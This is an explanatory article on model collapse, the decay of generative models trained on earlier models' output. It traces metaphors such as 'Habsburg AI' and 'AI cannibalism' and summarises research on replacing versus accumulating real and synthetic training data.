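# "AI cannibalism" and "Habsburg AI": the popular metaphors for model collapse and the research behind them

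## Where the phrases came from and what they claim

Model collapse is the degradation of successive generative AI models when each one trains on the output of earlier ones. The first preprint on it, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, dates from May 2023. Journalists and critics have mostly preferred more vivid names, such as "AI cannibalism", a snake eating its own tail, digital mad cow disease, a photocopy of a photocopy, and "Habsburg AI", after the royal house whose members married relatives for generations. Several of these metaphors are older than the preprint. They began as guesses about what would happen, and each implies its own account of why models would decay and whether anyone could stop it.

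### How AI output gets into training data

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or video after training on many examples. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, train on text split into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At each position in the text, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model is a workable statistical approximation of its training text. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Image generators work differently, but they also learn an approximation of their training pictures and produce new ones from it.

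Such an approximation is usually good for common cases and poor for rare ones. Statisticians call the rare cases the tails of the data, and they are easy to lose. Examples include an obscure dialect, an unusual disease or an atypical face. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a forgotten craft, and a model reproduces that rate perfectly. A set of 10,000 documents from this model has about a 37 per cent chance of never mentioning the craft. In that case, a new model trained only on that set cannot learn that the craft exists.

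Real data are texts, images and other data that people made or recorded from the world. Synthetic data are the output of a generative model. Companies often make synthetic data on purpose. PsyPost's *Is generative AI doomed?* explains that such data cost much less than human work and avoid some of the legal and ethical trouble of mass collection. Alex Dimakis, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave two more reasons in The Atlantic's *AI Is an Existential Threat to Itself*: artificial medical records can stand in for those of real patients, and a program can produce variations on the little text that exists in a rare language.

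Synthetic data also enter training sets by accident. For example, someone posts a chatbot's product description online, and months later a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects it. Unless the developer's filters catch it, the text enters the next training set alongside human writing. GlobeSt's *Generative AI's Popularity Could Cause Their Data Models to Collapse* (2024) described this route to readers in the property business. Each round, in which a model trains and its output helps train the next, is called a generation.

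### Habsburg AI

Jathan Sadowski, who studies emerging technologies at Monash University in Melbourne, coined "Habsburg AI" on This Machine Kills, a podcast Sadowski hosts. In a February 2023 tweet that spread the phrase more widely, Sadowski defined it as a system that has learned so much from other generative models' output that it turns into "an inbred mutant", probably with "exaggerated, grotesque features". Sadowski added that the idea needed its own essay and belonged to "the lineage of Potemkin AI". Brigitte Nerlich, who blogs about metaphors for AI, reprinted the tweet in April 2026 in Making Science Public's *'Habsburg AI'*.

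That earlier term comes from *Potemkin AI*, an essay Sadowski published in Real Life in August 2018. Potemkin was the Russian minister who, in the story, built fake villages to impress Catherine II. Sadowski applied the name to services that companies sell as automatic while people do the work out of sight. One example was SpinVox, a voicemail-to-text service that critics accused of using human transcribers. The podcast This Machine Kills returned to the subject in 2021 in *Potemkin AI (patreon teaser)*. Both terms concern the human work behind products sold as AI, which companies hide in Potemkin AI and which has become too scarce in the training data of Habsburg AI.

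The Habsburgs, especially the Spanish branch, kept power and territory in the family by marrying cousins to cousins and uncles to nieces. Infertility, infant deaths and deformities followed, including the jutting "Habsburg jaw" seen in court portraits. The Spanish line died out in 1700.

Sadowski's tweet came about three months before the Shumailov preprint, so the phrase was not based on that paper's experiments. By the summer of 2024 there were results to cite, and *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?* (Boyle, 2024), a story for the news agency AFP, quoted Sadowski as saying that the term had "aged very well". Sadowski also told AFP, more cautiously, that the open question for researchers and companies was "how much synthetic data is too much", which assumes that some amount is harmless. Newspapers that ran the story, such as The Guardian Nigeria, printed this remark too.

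Sadowski gave a fuller definition in March 2026 to the journalist Steffan Heuer for *Poisoning the AI well*, an article in the magazine of the private bank LGT. He said Habsburg AI means building models by "incestuous methods", using the output of other models instead of human data. He said such systems have "a higher chance" of exaggerated features, unexpected mutations and other weaknesses, because synthetic data lack the diversity of human data. According to Sadowski, nobody yet knows the tipping point. He added that companies might have made secret advances in synthetic data, but that they also need to play down the problem so that investors do not worry about the boom slowing.

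In 2023, "Habsburg AI" meant a model that had trained so heavily on AI output that it had already become a mutant. By 2026, it meant a way of building models that raises the risk of deformity. The difference matters for any test of the idea, because a healthy model trained only on synthetic data would count as Habsburg AI under the second definition but not the first.

### Eating, copying and breeding

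The eating metaphor is older than the Habsburg one. On 2 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the blogger jlongster (2022), in *Day 2*, asked what happens "if AI eats itself". The post sketched a future in which image generators get worse at each stage of training because their training sets take in more AI pictures, so businesses pay more for skilled human artists. The blogger allowed that it probably would not happen so clearly. The following February, TechCrunch's *AI is eating itself* (2023) reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had repeated a COVID conspiracy theory that disinformation researchers had coaxed out of ChatGPT a month earlier. Bing's chatbot looks up web pages while it composes an answer, so one AI was quoting another, and no new model had trained on the false text.

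*AI Is an Existential Threat to Itself*, a magazine article published soon after the Shumailov preprint, contains an early use of the word "cannibalism". It describes models consuming one another's outputs in "a sort of recursive cannibalism". It also reports that Shumailov's team first called the effect "model dementia", but dropped the name after critics objected that it trivialised a human illness. Aditi Raghunathan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the greater danger lay in flaws too subtle for current tests to catch. The article ends with a different image, of lead leaching into a water supply.

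Other outlets soon used their own versions. Analytics India Magazine wrote of "data cannibalism", and Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* combined metaphors of eating and poison. By the time TechTarget published *AI cannibalism explained*, Sean Michael Kerner's guide for business readers, the phrase had become a technical-sounding label for any training of AI on AI output. Kerner describes "offspring" models that inherit the biases of the model they feed on, drift from the original data and finally become useless. He recommends ordinary data management: curating data, tracking its origins, detecting AI content and collecting more human work.

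The ouroboros, the ancient emblem of a serpent eating its own tail, adds the idea of a loop to the eating metaphor. The University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to 'model collapse,' researchers warn* used it in a photo caption in August 2023, and GlobeSt used it a year later.

Researchers at Rice and Stanford universities introduced the comparison to mad cow disease, a fatal illness that spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. They named the loss of quality or diversity in self-consuming training Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after the disease ("autophagy" means self-eating). In a statement quoted by AFP, Richard Baraniuk, one of the Rice researchers, warned that MAD could poison the whole internet's data "if left uncontrolled for many generations".

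The photocopy image comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and also predates the preprint. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), published in The New Yorker on 9 February, opens with a Xerox machine at a German construction company in 2013. A floor plan listed three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy listed all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one version of similar-looking image patches and reused it. This is a form of lossy compression, which permanently discards information. Chiang argued that a language model compresses the web in a similar way, keeping the gist but losing the exact words and filling the gaps with plausible inventions. He compared training a new model on such output to repeatedly resaving a JPEG, or "making photocopies of photocopies".

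Chiang, unusually, specified that the analogy to lossy compression would no longer apply if a model began to produce text as good as its input and good enough to train its successors. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

The breeding metaphor returned in August 2023, when the technologist Louis Rosenberg proposed the term "generative inbreeding" in VentureBeat's *Generative inbreeding and its risk to human culture*. Rosenberg described a whole population rather than Sadowski's single deformed heir. In his account, the first models trained on a fairly clean "gene pool" of human work, but later ones would train on distorted copies and add still more distorted copies to the pool. He feared for human culture as much as for the software, because people also take their language and tastes from what surrounds them. He considered two remedies, AI detectors and watermarks (hidden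 marks that identify AI output), but had doubts about both. OpenAI had withdrawn its own text detector that July because it was too inaccurate, and anyone can defeat a text's watermark by editing the text.

The images agree that AI output makes poor food or poor ancestry for AI. They imply different things about how the damage happens and what would prevent it:

| Image | Cause | Speed | Inevitability | Cure |
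|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habsburg AI | A closed line of descent with too little variety | Slow, over several generations | Risk grows while the line stays closed | New blood, meaning data from outside |
| Generative inbreeding | Distorted copies mixing into a shared pool | Faster as more people use AI | Likely unless developers and governments act | Keep AI output out of the pool |
| Cannibalism | Models consuming their own kind | Harm with each meal | Avoidable, since diet is a choice | A different diet |
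| Ouroboros | A system that lives only on itself | Continuous | Complete, since the circle has no exit | Break the circle |
| Mad cow disease | Something harmful in the feed | Hidden for years, then rapid | Fatal once caught, but preventable | Ban the feed; no treatment afterwards |
| Photocopy of a photocopy | Detail lost in every copy | Steady, a little each time | Certain for anyone who copies copies | Go back to the original |

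### The spread of the metaphors, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 the technology critic Ed Zitron took up Sadowski's phrase in *Are We Watching The Internet Die?* but predicted a different outcome. He quoted the line about grotesque features, then argued that a Habsburg AI would instead be "increasingly more generic and empty", a slop of bland business language. He reasoned that platforms such as Google, Amazon and LinkedIn reward volume and people cannot write as fast as software, so the web that feeds future models fills with near-identical text. He also compared old human writing to low-background steel, which makers of radiation detectors salvage from ships that sank before the first nuclear tests. Like that steel, clean data would exist only in a limited stock from before the contamination.

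In July 2024 the journal Nature published a version of the Shumailov study, and the metaphors spread in the press. Some headlines claimed far more than Sadowski had. Fudzilla's *AI could be wiped out by the same illness* (2024) appeared on 29 August, and a day later The Week (2024) asked whether "AI cannibalization" was a problem. The trade press was blunter. TelecomTV's *Generative AI could soon eat itself* predicted that "digital inbreeding" would destroy the current kind of AI, and according to Digitalisation World's *The ouroboros*, the collapse had already arrived. In Worldcrunch's *AI Inbreeding*, an expert put the dangerous level at 0.01 per cent of contaminated data, a very low answer to Sadowski's question of how much is too much.

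The artist Martin Disley, a doctoral researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote software called Aesthetic Distillation that repeatedly retrains an image model on its own output. Disley wanted to expose the house style of Midjourney v5, a popular commercial image generator. Midjourney does not open its model to researchers, so Disley used an open-source imitation and asked it for portraits of men and women. According to CVF's *Habsburg AI Portrait Studies*, the range of images narrowed around the average, and the average style grew into caricature. The images therefore showed both the sameness Zitron described and the grotesque features Sadowski described. Disley printed two of the portraits in 2024 on banners that seem to sag under their own weight, and showed an animation at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. Disley picked the portraits from hundreds of candidates and retouched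 them, so they are artworks rather than measurements. Another art project, *Self Cannibalizing AI* (2024), explored feedback in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

By 2026 OWAD had a dictionary-style entry, *Habsburg AI*, with German translations. That April, Nerlich wrote a study of the whole family of metaphors and sorted them by what is harmed. Inbreeding metaphors describe harm to the models as a poisoned bloodline, while MAD describes harm to the stock of human knowledge as a poisoned well, for which Nerlich suggested the word "infeeding". Nerlich's main criticism is that both kinds of metaphor present "inevitable decay rather than a solvable engineering problem". This criticism fits the headlines of 2024 better than it fits Sadowski, who spoke of chances and tipping points, or Chiang, who named the condition under which the comparison would no longer hold. Nerlich also passed on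 the writer Gary Kim's advice to keep a good share of the original human data in every training set, and asked readers who knew the field whether that was realistic.

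## The case that models decay on their own output

In 2023, two research groups tested what happens when generative models train on their predecessors' output. Ilia Shumailov of Oxford and colleagues in Britain and Canada used probability theory and a small language model. The group at Rice and Stanford that coined the term "Model Autophagy Disorder" worked mostly with image generators. Both groups found that the models' output got worse within ten generations, and both attributed this mainly to chance, because any finite set of examples leaves something out.

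### Early and late collapse

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) divides model collapse into an early and a late stage. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the data. In late collapse, it mixes up different kinds of data, and its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

The preprint listed two sources of error. The Nature version, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, has three:

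- Statistical approximation error arises because each model learns from a finite number of examples, which may miss something by chance.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can settle on a poor fit even with unlimited data.

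The statistical error is the main one because sampling introduces new errors in every generation. A model that is too simple introduces error only once, since after the first generation the data already have a shape that the model can reproduce.

### Repeated sampling and genetic drift

To isolate the statistical error, Shumailov and colleagues imagined a perfect learner, which reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose one word in every 1,000 is "thimble", and each new training set is a sample of 1,000 words from the previous model. The word has about a 37 per cent chance of missing the next training set (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.368), and no later model can then bring it back. If it appears exactly once, it faces the same risk in the next generation. The chance that it has vanished rises to about 53 per cent after two generations and 84 per cent after ten.

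Words can disappear but never return, so the samples stop changing only when a single word is left. With a fixed sample size, the line of models reaches this state with probability 1. The surviving word is random, but more common words are more likely to survive. "Thimble" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that survives.

Collapse can take a long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word appeared in the original text. A word that appeared 1,000 times should last about a hundred times as long as one that appeared ten times.

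Biologists call this process genetic drift. In a small population, chance determines which gene variants reach the next generation, and a variant that nobody passes on is lost. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) drew the parallel with words in place of gene variants. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) showed that the perfect learner exactly reproduces the Wright-Fisher model, the standard mathematical model of drift.

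Geneticists measure diversity as the probability that two random picks differ. Suppose each generation trains on M draws from the previous model, and someone picks two words at random from the new model. With probability 1/M, both picks trace back to the same draw and must match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the old model, which differ as often as any two of its words did. Expected diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per generation. After t generations it is

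H_t = H_0 × (1 − 1/M)^t

where H_0 is the diversity at the start. With 100 draws per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations, and with 1,000 draws after about 693. Plant breeders use the same formula with 2N in place of M, because each of N individuals carries two copies of every gene. *Importance of Genetic Diversity Assessment in Crop Plants and Its Recent Advances* gives the example of a population of ten, which loses 5 per cent of its diversity per generation.

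The inbreeding metaphor fits best here. The Habsburgs' marriages kept the number of ancestors small, which has the same effect as a small M. *Evolutionary principles guiding amphibian conservation* identifies loss of variation and increased inbreeding as the main consequences of drift in small populations. Inherited deformities also require harmful recessive variants, which show their effects when a child receives two copies, and the word-counting model has no equivalent of these.

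The formula also shows why early collapse is easy to miss: overall diversity can stay almost the same while the tails disappear. With 1,000 draws, diversity falls by only 0.1 per cent in the first generation, but "thimble" has a 37 per cent chance of being gone.

Gilestro measured how far real networks, which learn imperfectly, depart from pure drift. Small networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, because they assign some probability even to items missing from their training data. An image generator lost variety faster than predicted, because it produced its most common outputs too often. When trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

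### The theorem about bell curves

For data that vary continuously, such as heights or the brightness of pixels, Shumailov and colleagues studied the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and spread. Each generation estimates both from a fixed number of samples, and the next set of samples comes from the estimated curve. They proved that the spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, so all the output ends up at a single point. They also proved that the expected distance between the current curve and the original data grows without limit.

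These two results are compatible because the expected distance is an average over all runs. In a typical run, the curve stops moving as it shrinks to a point, because the mean takes a random step in each generation and the steps get smaller with the spread. The expected distance keeps growing because of a few rare runs in which the spread first grows very large and carries the mean a very long way. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, found the same difference between typical runs and the average in the estimated spread alone, and they warned against judging collapse only by averages over all runs.

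The theorem does not give the number of generations it takes for the spread to reach zero. According to Suresh and colleagues, it takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each one, so a bell curve refitted to a million samples each time would need about a million generations.

Using more synthetic data in each generation can also hold off the decay. Xu and colleagues showed that, for a model that estimates only the mean, doubling the number of samples every generation keeps the expected squared error within twice that of the first model, which learned from real data. In general, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly, and faster still if the estimates are biased. Doubling soon requires very large training sets, about a million times the size of the original after twenty generations.

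### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues then tried the loop on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They fine-tuned it (gave the already trained model further training) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, from 115 to 34 on wikitext2.

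To make synthetic data, the researchers cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. It used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable drafts at each step and picks the best one at the end. The continuations formed a training set of the same size for the next model. The researchers continued this process to a ninth generation and repeated the whole experiment five times.

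In one condition, each model made five passes through its training data, and the team kept none of the original text. The models still learned part of the task, "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures are best read as the size of the loss, since the model trained on real text scored 34. The preprint's chart of the five runs fits that reading because it ranges from about 35 to 60.

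In the other condition, each model trained for ten passes over its data, which in every generation included a random 10 per cent of the original data. Performance showed "only minor degradation", with perplexities between about 32 and 42. The study that made model collapse famous therefore also contained early evidence that keeping some original data can limit it.

The best-known example of decay comes from a prompt about who designed English church towers before 1360. The model trained on real text continued it with a muddled but recognisable passage about Revival architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was a long list of languages. At the ninth, it described a place home to jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

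The researchers also used the model trained on real text to score the later models' output. More and more of that output was text the first model rated as highly probable, so the writing had become more typical. But the later models were also making new mistakes, producing a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced. Repetition was a possible explanation, since most language models repeat themselves. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, however, perplexity doubled and the later models did even worse.

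This is modest evidence about large commercial systems. OPT-125m was tiny even by 2023 standards, and the preprint reports only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned models. The team chose not to train a larger model from scratch because of the carbon emissions. Nine generations are also far fewer than the infinite series in the theorem, and the Nature paper acknowledges that complete collapse may not occur in a few steps. Beam search complicates the result further because it discards unlikely wording by design, which made the text more typical independently of sampling error.

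Shumailov and colleagues warned that a model that stops producing rare cases will serve marginalised groups worse, because rare cases often concern those groups. They also saw a "first mover advantage" for companies that had collected web text before AI output became common.

### Three self-consuming loops

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained every model from scratch and varied the supply of real data. They defined three loops:

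- In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trains only on the output of earlier models.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model trains on such output plus one fixed set of real data, which the researchers reuse every time.
- In the fresh data loop, each model trains on such output plus new real data, much as a company might crawl the web again for each new model.

"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" measured both quality, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity, the share of real images that fall within the generator's range. In one fully synthetic loop, the image generator StyleGAN2 learned from 70,000 photographs of faces, and each later model learned from 70,000 faces made by its predecessor. Quality and diversity both fell. A cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation and was plain by the fifth. Another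 loop began with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The generated digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

In those runs, the researchers used whatever the models produced. In practice, people keep the pictures they like best, and many generators have a setting that keeps output close to the typical case because such pictures tend to look better. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and describe its strength with a number λ, which is 1 when the generator draws on its full range and 0 when it makes only its most typical output.

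Sampling bias preserved the quality of the images but reduced their diversity faster. With λ at 0.7, the faces stayed clean but looked more and more alike, and the digits stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each numeral. For a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance (the square of the spread) in each generation, so at 0.7, on average less than 3 per cent of the variance remains after ten generations. Drift would remove as much variance in that time only if the sample were very small.

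Yoon and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in Stable Diffusion. They repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own pictures, starting from small collections such as Pokémon drawings and celebrity portraits. The pictures began to deteriorate in the third round and were unrecognisable two or three rounds later. The most important factor was the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt and therefore how strongly sampling is biased. Too much bias was harmful, and so was too little. At 7.5, a common choice, colours became saturated and patterns repeated, while at 1.0 the pictures became blurred. A value of about 2.5 slowed the decay of the Pokémon drawings.

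### Fixed and fresh real data

Alemohammad and colleagues next kept all 70,000 real photographs in every generation's training set, alongside the synthetic faces. Quality and diversity still declined over six generations, though more slowly than in the fully synthetic loop. They concluded that fixed real data only delay the decay. This experiment also kept the synthetic images from all earlier generations, so it resembles the accumulation experiments that later gave other researchers more hopeful results. Yoon and colleagues also found that real data gave limited protection. Even when 90 per cent of the images in each round were real, the measured distance from the originals doubled in six rounds.

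In the fresh data loop, the models stopped getting worse and settled at a stable level of performance. That level depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling bias, but not on how good the first model was. With enough fresh real data, quality and diversity did not degrade.

A modest amount of synthetic data even helped, because it carried information from real examples that earlier models had trained on and the current one had not. A fixed real set doesn't provide this benefit, since every model trains on all of it. In tests with bell curves, the researchers measured the benefit as the number of real samples that alone would give the same accuracy. Adding synthetic data raised that number until the amount passed a threshold, then lowered it. The threshold was high when real data were scarce, but stronger sampling bias reduced it. In simulations with even slight sampling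 bias, accuracy eventually almost stopped improving, however large the mixed training set became.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculated how quickly fresh data reduce the effect of old errors over successive generations of diffusion models. If a share α of each training set is fresh, an error from m generations ago keeps (1 − α)^(2m) of its original weight. After ten generations, an error keeps about 12 per cent of its weight if 10 per cent of the data are fresh, and about a millionth if half are. The formula assumes that each generation's training errors are small and eventually die away. If every generation adds new errors above some minimum size, the models cannot fully match the true data, whatever the share of fresh data. This limits their accuracy but does not by itself predict collapse, because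 a single model trained entirely on real data also has errors.

They also ran the loop for twenty generations on artificial data with five clusters. With 90 per cent fresh data the clusters stayed intact, with 50 per cent they spread somewhat, and with 10 per cent the points scattered more and more widely. This is the opposite of the narrowing in the bell-curve theorem, so decay does not always look like inbreeding.

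Gilestro's drift model helps explain why adding fresh real data works and where it falls short. New real examples maintain diversity in the training set, much as immigrants do in an isolated village. When these examples are a small minority of the set, their effect depends on their number rather than their share. One real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the original diversity, and ten preserve 95 per cent.

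Preserving rare items takes far more real data. To have even a 63 per cent chance of including an item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples, a developer must add about 10,000 real examples in every generation. The choice of examples also matters. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and used the whole supply of real data on one of them, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with only 7 per cent when the same supply was spread evenly over all ten.

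## The case that keeping real data prevents collapse

Most of the evidence for model collapse comes from experiments that replace all earlier data with synthetic data at each generation. Developers rarely work this way. When a company releases a model, old web pages and stored crawls remain available, and the model's output is added to them. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. When data accumulate, each new training set contains the original real data and all the synthetic data made since. In 2024 a group mostly from Stanford University found that accumulating data instead of replacing it removed most of the damage in its experiments.

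### Replacement and accumulation compared

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both set-ups on three kinds of model. Their small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) were trained on TinyStories, a dataset of about 470 million tokens of stories in kindergarten-level English. In each generation, an untrained model went through the training set once and then wrote a new collection as large as TinyStories. This collection either replaced the old training set or was added to it.

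For the smallest model, perplexity on unseen stories started at about 6.2 (converted from the logarithm given in the paper). It rose to 10.9 by the fourth generation and 18.4 by the tenth under replacement, but fell slightly under accumulation, to 5.7 by the fourth. The larger models followed the same pattern. By the eighth generation of replacement, the 125-million-parameter model produced made-up words such as "possibilitant".

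The difference was far greater when the researchers biased the models' sampling towards likely words. Perplexity reached nearly 19,000 by the tenth generation when new data replaced the old, but was still below 6 at the fourth generation when data accumulated.

Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from, which could explain their advantage. To test this, the team enlarged the all-synthetic training sets to the same size. This lowered fourth-generation perplexity from 10.9 to 8.8, compared with 5.7 under accumulation, so size explained part of the difference and the retained data explained the rest. Longer training probably also explains why the accumulating models improved on the first generation, since they improved more when the first model had seen only a fifth of the stories.

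GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whatever their source, but provides little evidence about human writing in particular.

The second test used a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, initially trained on 40,000 examples. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the model's error jumped as soon as it trained on synthetic data and then changed little. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed roughly constant for eight generations.

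The results for faces were less clear. The team trained variational autoencoders, which compress pictures into short lists of numbers and rebuild them, on about 200,000 photographs. With replacement, the generated faces all ended up looking much the same. Accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the error still crept up, and the models almost stopped generating glasses and other accessories, which is how the loss of tails begins. They could still represent these features, because they could reconstruct photographs of people in glasses and hats.

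### Why the error levels off

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. The first model learns the rule from T real examples. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If each example has d input values and the noise has variance σ², the first model's expected squared error is

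c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With 100 input values, a noise variance of 1 and 1,101 examples, the error after the first round of fitting, c, is 0.1. After n rounds, the error is c × n under replacement and c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) under accumulation. If the training sets are entirely synthetic but grow by 1,101 examples per round, the error is c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

| Set-up | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
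|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10c | 100c | Grows without limit |
| Ever larger all-synthetic sets | 2.93c | 5.19c | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| Accumulation | 1.55c | 1.63c | Never exceeds 1.645c |

The squares arise because each new batch follows the current model's rule plus random noise, so only the noise can move the next fit. In round k, the batch makes up 1/k of the training set, so its noise moves the fit 1/k as far as it would alone and adds 1/k² as much squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, even though real data falls to 10 per cent of the training set after ten rounds and 1 per cent after a hundred.

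Accumulation limits the decay but cannot remove the first model's error, because the later batches contain no new information about the true rule. The inputs never change and only the answers are synthetic, so rare cases cannot disappear in this setup.

Ott's 2025 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Context Collapse*, extended results of this kind from averages to almost every individual run. For linear regression and bell curves, Ott showed that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data.

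### Eight definitions of collapse

These results seem to contradict the face experiment of Alemohammad and colleagues, who concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decay. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the error in that experiment's chart levelling off at a fairly low value, and took this as support for their own position.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, traced the dispute to differing definitions of collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues had counted any increase in error as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only an increase without limit. In Schaeffer and colleagues' reading, the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped growing. Two of the four authors, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, were not neutral, because they had also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper.

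In 28 papers, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions, some of them never stated openly. They also worked out which ones the linear-regression model meets:

| What counts as collapse | Under replacement | Under accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Yes | No |
| Error rises at all | Yes | Yes |
| Error grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No | No |
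| Extra data help less than extra real data would | Yes | Yes |
| Distinct kinds of data vanish or blur together | No | No |
| Rare cases vanish | No | No |
| Output appears that has no counterpart in the real data | No | No |

Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment is just as ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that perplexity rose at first, then settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's level. They did not regard this as unlimited error or a loss of rare cases. It was collapse only by the definition in the table's last row, because later models produced text that the first would almost never have written.

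The dispute over the face chart is therefore mostly about words, since both sides accept that the pictures got worse and neither shows the error growing without limit. Some disagreement about facts remains. The error of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' face models was still rising when the experiment ended. They also cited an earlier study by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, in which a different image generator, trained on a much smaller collection, deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated. This seemed to happen only when each generation added twice as many synthetic images as the entire existing stock. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

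A larger gap in the case for accumulation concerns the tails of the data distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work linking accumulation to any kind of collapse other than rising average error. They predicted that error would neither explode nor grow without limit, but that the tails of the real data would be lost to an unknown extent. Their view on the loss of tails is close to that of Shumailov and colleagues.

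They also argued that total collapse is too remote to matter. For the perfect learner that copies word frequencies, the expected time until only one word remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimated that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse, even if each model's output replaced the earlier data. This estimate is reassuring only about total collapse, since words that appear once or twice can vanish in the first few generations.

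### Strong model collapse

A further objection is that even a small synthetic share can do lasting harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data, in which the synthetic answers follow a slightly wrong rule. When examples greatly outnumber input values, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²m

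where n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and m is the mismatch, the average squared difference between the right and wrong rules' answers. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

Suppose there are 100 input values and both the noise variance and the mismatch are 1. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01. If 1 per cent of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, which is negligible by comparison. At a million examples the two terms are equal, and adding more of the same mixture then helps little. With 10 per cent synthetic data, the terms are already equal at 10,000 examples. Strong model collapse thus means that improvement stalls, the fifth definition in the table above, which can happen even when a model is very good.

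In this setting, giving synthetic examples less weight solved the problem only if their weight fell towards zero. Networks trained on handwritten digits showed the predicted plateau. Dohmatob and colleagues found weaker evidence in language models. They trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, again written by an AI model, and moderate shares of synthetic data slowed improvement. They expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

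This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two make different assumptions about the source of the synthetic data. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) pointed out in *When Models Don't Collapse* that Dohmatob and colleagues analysed one round with a "bad" source, while accumulation studies follow a series of models that begins with real data. In the accumulation model, the mismatch comes from the models' own estimation error, which shrinks as the batches grow, whereas in strong model collapse the mismatch stays fixed however much data there is. The formula therefore matters most when a generator has a persistent flaw, such as a tendency to produce typical output.

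*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a large-scale 2025 study of language models, offers a partial reply. It found that one round of training on synthetic data does not necessarily worsen performance. Most of the benefits came from rephrased versions of existing text. Textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. In the formula's terms, rephrasing may keep the mismatch small.

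### Conditions for accumulation to work

Linear regression is a very simple case, so Barzilai and Shamir studied accumulation for maximum likelihood estimation in general. This method chooses the parameter values that make the training data most probable, and language-model training is an approximate version of it. Each generation adds n synthetic samples to the original n real ones. They proved that, with high probability, the estimated parameters stay within a distance proportional to 1/√n of the true ones for any number of generations. This requires n to grow with the number of generations, but only as a power of its logarithm.

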